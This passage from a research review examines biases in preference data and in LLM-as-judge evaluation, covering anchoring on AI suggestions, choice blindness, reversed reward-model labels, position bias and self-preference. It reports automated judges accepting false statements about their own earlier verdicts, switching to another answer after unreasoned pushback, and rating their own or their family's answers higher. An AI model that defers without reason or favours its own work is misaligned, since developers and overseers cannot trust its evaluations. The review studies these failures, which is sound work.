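One explanation for these results is *anchoring*, the pull of a previously seen number, label or item on the next judgment. A more benign explanation is that raters choosing among 20 labels overlook some that apply, then notice them when the model suggests them. The raters' labels would then move toward the model's because the model was right.

Schroeder and colleagues can't rule out that the suggestions corrected people's mistakes, because their labels have no answer key. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other with an F1 of 0.62. Two labelers would score about the same on rare labels if each had an F1 of 0.79 against the correct labels and their errors were independent (0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62). The numbers therefore fit correction as well as anchoring. Comparing people who saw GPT-4's suggestions with people who saw Llama's would help tell the two apart, since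 correction should make the groups' labels more alike while anchoring should keep them different.

Choi and colleagues have some evidence that suggestions do more than remind raters of labels they might have overlooked. Before assigning topics, the experts had to list them. The two who saw GPT-4's list of 22 topics mostly merged or removed its entries and ended with 12, while the two who worked alone ended with 27. The final list that all four agreed on included five topics missing from GPT-4's list. Reminders can explain why raters add labels, but not why they stop looking for topics the model missed. This evidence is weak because each group had only two experts.

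The two explanations are easier to separate when experimenters plant the errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had prepared the figures and knew which were wrong.

Participants accepted 18% of suggested figures with a misprint, such as two swapped digits. They accepted about 23% of figures taken from the wrong year or category and 69% of those that broke the accounting rules. Many people would probably have got the accounting rules wrong without any suggestion. But someone reading a number from a table is very unlikely to make exactly the misprint the researchers planted, so participants who accepted a misprint must have done so without checking it properly.

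Beck and colleagues also made disagreeing more work for half the participants, who had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and there was no difference after controlling for personal characteristics. According to the abstract, requiring corrections reduces engagement and leads people to accept wrong suggestions, but it did not lower overall accuracy in this task.

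A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also had little effect on responses to later items.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI favorably missed more errors and were less accurate. Skeptics rejected more suggestions, including correct ones. Their advantage probably depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Four of the seven scored suggestions contained errors, so suspicion helped. If only one in twenty had been wrong, the same suspicion would mostly have led participants to change correct labels.

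In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators label social media comments about the housing market, first on their own and then by correcting a model's labels. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the distribution of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, so the change probably wasn't caused by differences between the two rounds' comments. Practice may explain some of the added agreement, because the assisted round came second.

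Francis and colleagues call this convergence an erosion of human subjectivity. Whether it is a loss depends on why the annotators had disagreed. The suggestions may have improved the labels if the annotators had been careless, but if they had real differences of opinion about housing, the new labels make the model's view look like a human consensus. We can't tell which happened from the rise in agreement.

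### Choices swapped after the fact

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their answer after they give it. The method comes from research on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that one's choice has been replaced. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from the same Anthropic dataset that Dsouza and Kovatchev used. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected response and asked why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, this page instead showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The page didn't identify the response by letter or show the other response.

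Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps. Wu had language models sort the written justifications, then checked the results by hand.

| What the rater wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the rejected response on the screen | 21% |
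| Praise too vague to trace to either | 35.5% |

In one case, a participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other response in its place, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Such cases make up only a fifth of the swaps. Participants more often gave reasons that fit their real choice.

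A rater who didn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had never objected described what had happened. They may have assumed that the website was faulty, or seen no point in objecting. Wu argues that whether raters notice doesn't matter to developers if they stay silent, because the record is wrong either way.

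Undetected swaps don't prove that the first choice was arbitrary. A rater comparing two replies about coffee might have a good reason to choose the one that mentions blood pressure, then forget which one they chose. Showing raters the same pair again would test whether their choices are arbitrary, but Wu leaves this to future work.

The study has better evidence that many preferences were weak. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when random choices would match about half. Many pairs were probably close, and a swap between two similar responses is easy to miss and fairly harmless.

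The swaps also changed only what participants saw after they had chosen, so the experiment shows that raters are bad at catching errors in a record of their own choices. This is a practical problem because such errors occur. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that was found only through manual inspection months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

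### Automated judges told that they chose the other answer

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge chose between the responses in 200 pairs and explained its choices. In a second message, Wu calmly told the judge it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33%.

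This test was easier than the human one because the judge's first answer was still in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated it with judges that had stated only a choice, without reasons. Four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often in this version, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges rejected the false statement almost every time in both versions, and one accepted it less often in the second. The surge "from near-zero to over 50%" described in the abstract therefore did not occur in every judge.

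Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated which response the judge had chosen, then said the other was much better and asked the judge to reconsider. A coding error spoiled this condition for two models. Among the other thirteen, the median judge switched to the other response 91.4% of the time.

Another person's opinion is some evidence about which response is better, but here it was given without a reason. A judge that defers to it nine times in ten adds little information of its own. The result also shows that a judge can switch from its earlier choice even when the conversation states that choice correctly.

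Wu reports that judges were easier to mislead when their initial preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it went against the dataset's human label, and a judge can disagree with people without being uncertain.

### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu's last experiment measured how much wrong labels damage a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the preferences in 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The *reward margin* is how much higher a reward model scores the preferred response than the rejected one, averaged over test pairs. The smaller model's margin fell by half when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's fell by half at 32.6%.

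Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, changed much less. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Wu presents this as damage that the usual accuracy check would miss. The arithmetic of random errors predicts much of it, though. If raters prefer A with probability P, and someone reverses a random share s of the labels, then the recorded labels favor A with probability

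P′ = ½ + (1 − 2s)(P − ½)

Reversing 25% of the labels moves every preference halfway toward an even split, but the preferred response stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. A well-trained reward model should therefore give smaller margins but keep mostly the same winners. A halved margin largely means that the model is less confident, which is appropriate when its data are less reliable.

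The reversed labels also did some harm. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's preferred response differed from the clean model's in 11% of test pairs, although two clean models trained separately might also differ on some. Wu also had reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored their choices with a clean reward model. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were wrong and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The scores given by models trained on wrong labels still rose as they had more responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen an improvement.

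Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Unwarranted shifts in human ratings could therefore do disproportionate harm if they fall mainly on close comparisons.

None of this shows how many labels are wrong in practice. The human experiment can't measure that because its swaps never entered any training data.

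### Whether raters have preferences to report

Wu takes the three experiments as evidence that raters construct their preferences when someone asks for them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* by Ghafouri and colleagues makes the fullest argument for this view. It has five premises:

1. Training on ratings assumes that raters hold preferences about responses and that the rating task records them.
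2. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one from whatever the question brings to mind.
3. They do this most on contested or unfamiliar questions, which matter most for aligning AI with human values.
4. A genuine preference should stay the same when someone repeats the question or rewords it without changing its meaning.
5. Ratings collected for AI often fail this test, and the failures push the results in one direction.

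Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

Decades of research support the second premise. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier than answering an abstract question, so this inconsistency may be less of a problem for many ratings of AI.

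Their own data give the third premise little support. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with models, they found 44 cases where one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Eighteen were greetings and other routine exchanges, eight were factual questions and only four concerned contested values. They judged that the rater had no preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. Because they selected the cases for being inconsistent, the sample can't show how common inconsistency is. Some of the changes may also have been reasonable, since identical exchanges can follow different earlier turns.

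The last two premises face a simpler explanation. On the ordinary-noise view, each rating is a real opinion plus a random error, and averaging over many raters removes the error. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They considered three pairs of prompts equivalent in meaning:

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
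|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The question about the app fits the noise view. Many people gave the two wordings very different scores, but the averages are only a point apart. The reactor prompts don't fit it, because their averages differ by 15 points, and adding more raters wouldn't remove that difference. However, the two reactor prompts may not mean the same thing. The first is about rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the second is about maximizing power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, so someone who finds the first more alarming may have a reason.

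In a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers argue that random noise would not shift scores in one direction like this.

"Inconsistency" here refers to how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, compared with random sets of that rater's scores. It doesn't mean that the rater changed their answer to the same question. A rater who calls every prompt about privacy very harmful would count as consistent, but a rater who distinguishes a question about school records from a request for help with stalking could count as inconsistent, despite probably being more careful.

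Random noise can also shift average ratings in one direction when a scale has ends. Someone who answers at random between 0 and 100 averages about 50, which looks lenient if careful raters would give a dangerous prompt 80. If noise explains the difference, inconsistent raters should score harmful prompts lower than careful raters do, and harmless prompts higher. Real leniency would lower both scores, so comparing scores on the harmless prompts separately could help decide between the two explanations.

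The 18.6% figure is hard to reconstruct. The appendix reports that the majority label changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the analysis covered 150 prompts, 17 would be about 11%, and only the sum of the two counts would come close to 18.6%.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the title. As Ghafouri and colleagues accept, a rater who has no settled view but picks A three times in four still provides usable information. Averaging can recover that information, but it fails when the wording of the task pushes most raters the same way. Developers can't detect this problem by collecting more ratings with the same wording.

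## The order in which answers are shown

When a rater compares two answers, one has to come first. In the coffee transcript, the reply about coffee is to the right of a longer answer, and an experimenter could swap them without changing their wording. *Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of its place. Since an answer's place doesn't affect its quality, any rating shift this bias causes is unwarranted.

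### The swap test

The *swap test* shows a rater the same pair of answers twice, once with answer A first and once with answer B first. A rater who picks the same answer both times has chosen based on the answer rather than its position. The flip rate here is the share of pairs on which the rater picked the same position both times, and so chose a different answer each time.

An unsure rater may change their answer by chance when the order is swapped, so a flip doesn't prove position bias. Chance alone produces flips toward each position equally often. If a rater picks A with probability p whatever the order, the chance of picking the answer shown first both times is p(1 − p), and the chance of picking the answer shown second both times is the same. If flips toward one position are clearly more common, the rater favors that position.

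Three invented judges show why the test also needs a control in which nothing moves. All three have a flip rate of 20%.

| Result on 100 pairs | Unsure judge | Judge that leans to first place | Judge whose lean varies by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A in both orders | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Picks B in both orders | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Picks first place twice | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Picks second place twice | 10 | 2 | 10 |
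| Changes its verdict when the same order is repeated | 20 | 4 | 4 |

The unsure judge changes its verdict just as often when the answers are shown again in the same order, so its flips are noise. The judge whose position bias varies between pairs gets the same swap-test result, but it rarely changes its verdict when the order is unchanged. Order must therefore cause most of its flips, favoring the first answer in some pairs and the second in others.

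Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran both the swap and the control in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models wrote summaries of nearly equal length for 200 *Guardian* science articles, and four judges had to pick the better summary in each pair. These are the results when the summaries came before the article in the prompt. The repeats cover 50 of the articles.

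| Judge | Changed on a repeat | Changed on a swap | First place twice | Second place twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.9% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 48.6% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 32.7% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 23.7% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The first three judges clearly favor the answer shown second. GPT-OSS-120b favors almost neither position overall, and well over half of its flips could be noise, though the rest suggest that it favors different positions for different pairs. A developer who only checked whether GPT-4o-mini repeats its verdicts would think it extremely reliable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this combination of stable verdicts and strong position bias the consistency–bias paradox.

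If a judge gives a numerical score, the swap test can separate the effects of content and order. Let s(A, B) be the score when A comes first, with a positive score favouring the first answer. The content part is ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)], and the order part is ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)]. If s(A, B) is +2 and s(B, A) is +1, the content part is 0.5 and the order part is 1.5, so the judge picks the answer shown first both times. In the Bradley–Terry formula with a context term, the content part is qA − qB and the order part is b.

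*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used this split to correct its earlier result. Its trained evaluator had reached 95.2% accuracy on a test that always put the preferred reply first. The order part of the evaluator's scores was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part, so it had reached that accuracy largely by favouring whichever reply came first.

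### Position bias in people

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none gave position as a reason.

Human raters of AI responses seem to favour one position much less than automated judges do. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human preferences, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1%. If this means they chose the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, the gap is worth about 18 Elo points. Some of it may not be position bias, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well people and models understand persuasion, has a similar problem. The correct answer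 came second in most of the items its annotators saw, so they chose the second answer partly because it was correct. Only a swap test or a random order can separate position bias from answer quality, which makes the evidence on people weak compared with the evidence on automated judges.

### Carry-over from one item to the next

Order also matters across a session. Someone who has just read three furious reviews may find the next complaint mild. Toker, Sarne and Schler studied this in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (2024), with 17 experiments and 1,640 annotators. The annotators scored customer reviews one at a time, from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive), and couldn't go back. Some began with the most negative reviews and others with the most positive. A score's error was its distance from the average score many annotators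 had given the same review.

The experiments confirmed that early reviews bias later scores. To reduce the bias, Toker and colleagues had annotators label three extra reviews before the 15 that counted. The researchers chose these by training models to predict which opening reviews lead to small errors later, using features such as a review's length and how far its average score lies from either end of the scale. Annotators who started with the chosen reviews made substantially smaller errors than those who started with three random reviews or with none. Since the random reviews also gave annotators practice, the benefit didn't come from practice alone.

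The method adds a fifth to the work in sessions this short. It also treats the average annotator as correct, so a considered minority view is counted as an error. The texts were customer reviews of food and hotels, so the size of the benefit for AI responses is unknown.

Beck and colleagues found no such carry-over from the first three suggestions in their greenhouse gas task, but that doesn't contradict Toker's result. A person checking a figure can look it up in the table, whereas "strongly negative" has no fixed meaning, so people tend to judge it against whatever came before. Beck's experiment also varied how far people could trust a source of suggestions, while Toker's varied how extreme the first items were.

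### Automated judges since 2023

Two papers made position bias in automated judges widely known in 2023. Wang and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that the choice of answer order could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench, tested GPT-4 and Claude as judges and found a position bias that *HelpSteer2-Preference* puts at between 25% and 75%. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reported that the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest. When the largest version did this, it chose the answer shown first 94% of the time.

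Tests from 2026 produced very different results on whether larger models solve the problem. Norman and colleagues ran swap tests with 16 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked judges about advertising in AI responses. A benchmark @LechMazur (2026) announced in April had judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story.

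| Test | Verdicts that changed after a swap |
|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues, MT-Bench | 9% (median judge) |
| Norman and colleagues, JudgeBench | 17% (median judge) |
| *LLMAdBench*, average over six ratings | 27% to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Zarei and colleagues, forced choice | 24% to 53%, depending on judge and prompt |
| @LechMazur | 45% (median judge), 66% for GPT-5.4 |

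The tests treat ties differently, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, a judge's sensitivity to position on one task does little to predict its sensitivity on another. GPT-5.4 was the most position-sensitive model on the edited stories, but in *LLMAdBench* it was the only judge with no clear overall preference for one position in either condition.

Norman and colleagues also rank judges by how far their share of choices for the response shown first is from one half. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 is almost perfect (0.4 percentage points) and Qwen 3 8B is the worst (19.2). The ranking needs some caution because the measure probably reflects ties as well as order. If a judge always picks a winner, its flip rate must be at least twice this distance, but Llama 3.3 70B has a distance of 5.7 points and flips on only 7.7% of pairs.

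The favored position also varies. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for one pair. The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were much closer, at 68 and 38. In *PerSo*, 12 of 15 models chose the first option 45% to 58% of the time, and the other three favored the second. On the edited stories, the average model picked the version it saw first 63% of the time.

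*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents *JudgeBiasBench*, which tests for twelve biases. Nine of the tests alter the responses, for example by adding citations to the worse one, while the other three keep both responses fixed. The position test shows the better answer first, then second, and measures the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong. This share ranges from 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The test detects only a bias toward the first answer. A judge biased toward the second answer improves when the better answer moves there, so Claude Haiku 4.5 might score well despite its strong bias.

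In another fixed-response test, the judge was told that most people prefer the worse answer. This overturned between 8.8% and 43.6% of correct verdicts. In the last test, a short phrase was inserted between the answers, as if the writer had stopped to think again. This overturned 7.1% to 33.7% of correct verdicts, perhaps because judges read the second answer as a correction of the first.

### Repeating the same comparison

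Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much verdicts vary when the same comparison is repeated. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that question. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly three questions in ten, but on 28% of questions more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority.

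Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output. Setting it to zero cut the share of dissenting verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the normal temperature, it took 11 verdicts for their majority to have a 95% probability of matching the majority of all 50.

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions, but this is probably not position bias. The order varied at random across the 50 repeats, and "answer A" was always one that GPT-4o-mini had written. If the 72% refers to that answer, it shows a preference for certain answers, possibly the judge's own. If it refers to whichever answer was shown first, a judge with a clear favourite would have split its votes about evenly between the two positions, yet many questions had unanimous votes. Because the order was random, the 13.6% includes any effect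 of position as well as noise.

### What makes position bias larger

Close pairs produce more flips, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies. A judge with no randomness flips exactly when the quality gap between the answers is smaller than the size of b. The same b could cause few flips on MT-Bench, where one answer is much better in many pairs, and many flips on two versions of one story. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judges and found this pattern, with position bias depending strongly on the quality gap.

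Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs on which judges flipped, choosing a different summary when the order was reversed, were barely more similar in wording or meaning than the other pairs. This is weak evidence against the role of quality in flipping, because all the summaries were close paraphrases, and two texts can be similar even if one leaves out the main finding. The flip rates are probably higher than usual because the researchers had equalized the summaries' length. Before they did, judges picked the longer summary 74% of the time, and a judge that favors longer summaries will often choose the same one in both orders.

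When *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two identical answers in plain text, the judges declared a tie every time. Order affected their verdicts only when one answer displayed citations and the other didn't. This shows that the judges don't favour a position regardless of the answers, but identical texts are easy to recognize, so the test provides little evidence about how order affects different answers of equal quality.

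Shi and colleagues found that the length of the answers only weakly influenced the effect of order. *AgentLens* (2026) swapped the order of long records of coding agents' work in two comparisons, one close and one lopsided, and all five of its measures still favoured the same side. These measures are averages, so individual verdicts may have changed without reversing the overall result.

When there are more candidates, a judge is more likely to change its choice when the order changes, even if its bias stays the same. A judge choosing at random picks the same answer twice half the time when there are two answers, but only a quarter of the time when there are four. Four answers also have 24 possible orders, so a single swap no longer tests every order.

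The wording of the judge's prompt can even reverse which position the judge favors. Zarei and colleagues changed their prompt to let the judge answer "Equal". When the summaries came before the article, GPT-4o-mini gave that answer in only 0.5% of its verdicts, but the share in which it chose the summary shown first rose from 37.2% to 59.5%. Its flip rate changed little, from 45.9% to 42.1%, so a developer tracking that number alone would have missed the reversal.

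The tie option worked better when judges also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them on separate criteria. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% compared with using the same criteria alone. With both changes, though, judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called most of the rest ties.

### Why order matters

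Nisbett and Wilson suggested that their shoppers had a habit of looking around before deciding, which favours whatever they see last. *HelpSteer2-Preference* similarly suggests that the response its annotators read second makes the stronger impression. Neither source tested its explanation.

Order can influence a language model's verdict because each token usually draws only on earlier ones, so the model processes the second answer in light of the first, but not the reverse. This asymmetry doesn't determine which answer benefits. The favored position varied in the 2026 findings, which suggests that something else determines it.

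One possible explanation for the effect of order is each response's distance from the instructions. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that its judges favoured the second response, which was closer to the question at the end of the prompt. The judges' agreement with people rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the response that people preferred came second instead of first.

Zarei and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. When the article came before the summaries, the second summary was closest to the final question, but three of the four judges favoured the first, which was next to the article. When the article came after the summaries, all four favoured the second, though GPT-OSS-120b by only one percentage point. The favoured summary was therefore next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Only GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in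 both layouts, as the instruction explanation predicts.

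## Author labels and self-preference in automated judges

Swapping the order of two answers cancels out the advantage of position, but not a judge's bias toward an answer it wrote. A judge can easily end up rating its own answer, because developers use the same few strong models to write and rate answers. A judge that rates its own answer above equally good answers by others shows *self-preference*, and it can do so even when nobody tells it who wrote each answer.

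A source label can have a separate effect, because the judge may react to the named author regardless of who wrote the text. A prompt can also imply authorship without a label, for instance by placing the text in one of the judge's own earlier turns.

### Crossing the true author with the stated one

Suppose a model rates two replies about coffee, its own and another model's, and sees a correct label on each. If it scores its own reply higher, the reply may be better, the judge may favor its own way of writing, or it may be reacting to the label. An experimenter can separate the label from the text by also showing false labels, so that each reply appears once as the judge's own and once as another model's. This gives four conditions:

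score = β₀ + βL × label + βA × author + βLA × label × author

Here "label" is 1 if the prompt describes the text as the judge's own, and "author" is 1 if the judge actually wrote it. βL is the effect of the label, βA is the effect of true authorship, and βLA shows whether the label's effect depends on who wrote the text. An experiment with only true labels changes "label" and "author" together, so it can't separate their effects.

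Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026) used this design with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove any trace of writing style, they had each model pick 20 ingredients for a story from the same 200 ready-made sentences instead of writing its own. Each model repeated the task 30 times. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The label described a selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model".

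| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label. Compared with scores given without a label, six judges raised the selections labeled as their own and lowered those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised selections labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered those labeled as another model's.

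The table shows no effect of the true author largely because of how Chae and colleagues chose the selections. They paired each judge's own selections with others that the same judge had scored almost equally in a blind round. If a judge inflated its own selections by a full point, they would be paired with selections that were really a point better, and the two would still look equal. The table is therefore good evidence about labels, but it can't show that self-preference is absent.

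*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) crossed authors and labels without such matching. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 90 texts, and one model from each company scored all of them for writing quality from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, and it named a model, a person or no author.

| Judge | Own company's text, no author named | Own company's text, under its own name instead of a rival's | Any text, under an AI name instead of a person's |
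|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

The first column is the difference between the score a judge gave its own company's texts and the score predicted from the judge's general harshness and the texts' general quality. Two judges favored their own company's writing and one marked it down. The text clearly affected these judges' scores more than the name did. GPT-6.1 Sol in particular clearly preferred OpenAI's writing but hardly reacted to OpenAI's name.

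### Measuring self-preference when authors are hidden

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer, but the best model in a group should pick its own answer often. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a "gold" judgment, which stands in for the answer's real quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) instead compares answers of equal quality, against a baseline that excludes the judge's own answers. Its quality scores came from automated judges and cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation, but any preference those judges share also affects the quality scores.

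A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A model that gets a hard question wrong will probably also struggle to recognize the right answer, and may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't identify the better one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Chae et al., 2026) corrects for this by measuring how often the judge votes for a similarly poor answer from another model, and counts only the excess votes for the judge's own answers as self-preference. With this correction, the paper attributes almost 90% of the self-preference originally measured to uncertainty.

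Chae and colleagues' own blind round gave a similar result. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the harshness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. Such judges seem to favor their own work if it is weak, because they rate it about the same as everyone else's while the other judges rate it lower.

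Self-preference may still occur in ordinary use. Judges may favor their own answers for their phrasing, structure or choice of evidence, and a selection of ready-made sentences contains little of that. Behind the average, the adjusted effect also differed substantially from judge to judge.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with medical answers. Eight models answered 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown in random order without the models' names. To hold answer quality constant, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that answer.

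| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the others gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

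The first two columns are calculated from the win rates and differences that Ansari and colleagues report. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap was about the same (1.26 places) when judges ranked a sample of the answers without a list of criteria. It shrank to between 0.53 and 0.62 places in simulated consultations with patients.

The figures for the two Qwen models are hard to interpret because of the same problem with uncertain judges. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answers at 4.5 on average. For Qwen 3.5 122B, that would look like a preference of about two places, so a little randomness could account for its figure of 0.73. Randomness can't explain the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges already placed its answers near the middle, or for Claude Opus 5, because randomness would have moved its answers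 down.

Other ways of measuring self-preference give very different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Terra probably scores all answers harshly, so anyone relying on the raw scores alone would have concluded that it was biased against itself.

### Preference for a model's family

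Judges may favor a style that their whole model family shares. Ansari and colleagues found that judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, and placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the seven other judges did. The study doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own answers from its preference for those of the other model in its family, but these two averages allow a rough estimate. Let O be how many places higher a judge ranks its own answers than judges from other families do, and S the same difference for the other family member's answers. Then (O + S)/2 = 1.27, and O − S/7 = 1.22 because one of the seven other judges belongs to the same family. Solving these gives an O of about 1.4 and an S of about 1.2.

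On this estimate, judges favored their sibling's answers almost as much as their own, so most of the effect probably doesn't depend on a model recognizing its own work. Models from one company probably learn similar ideas of what a good answer looks like, then apply them when writing and judging.

Another possibility is that judges favor text that is more predictable to them. Chae and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges preferred text with lower perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts more easily. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests this by recording the probability each judge assigns to each answer and checking how much of the family preference remains after adjusting for that probability.

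Ansari and colleagues use the other judges as the standard, so these preferences are errors only if those judges are right. The other judges could instead share a bias that GPT-5.6 Sol lacks. Blinded physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that GPT-5.6 Sol rates its own answers differently from the other judges, but not which ratings are closer to a clinician's.

### Stating who wrote the text

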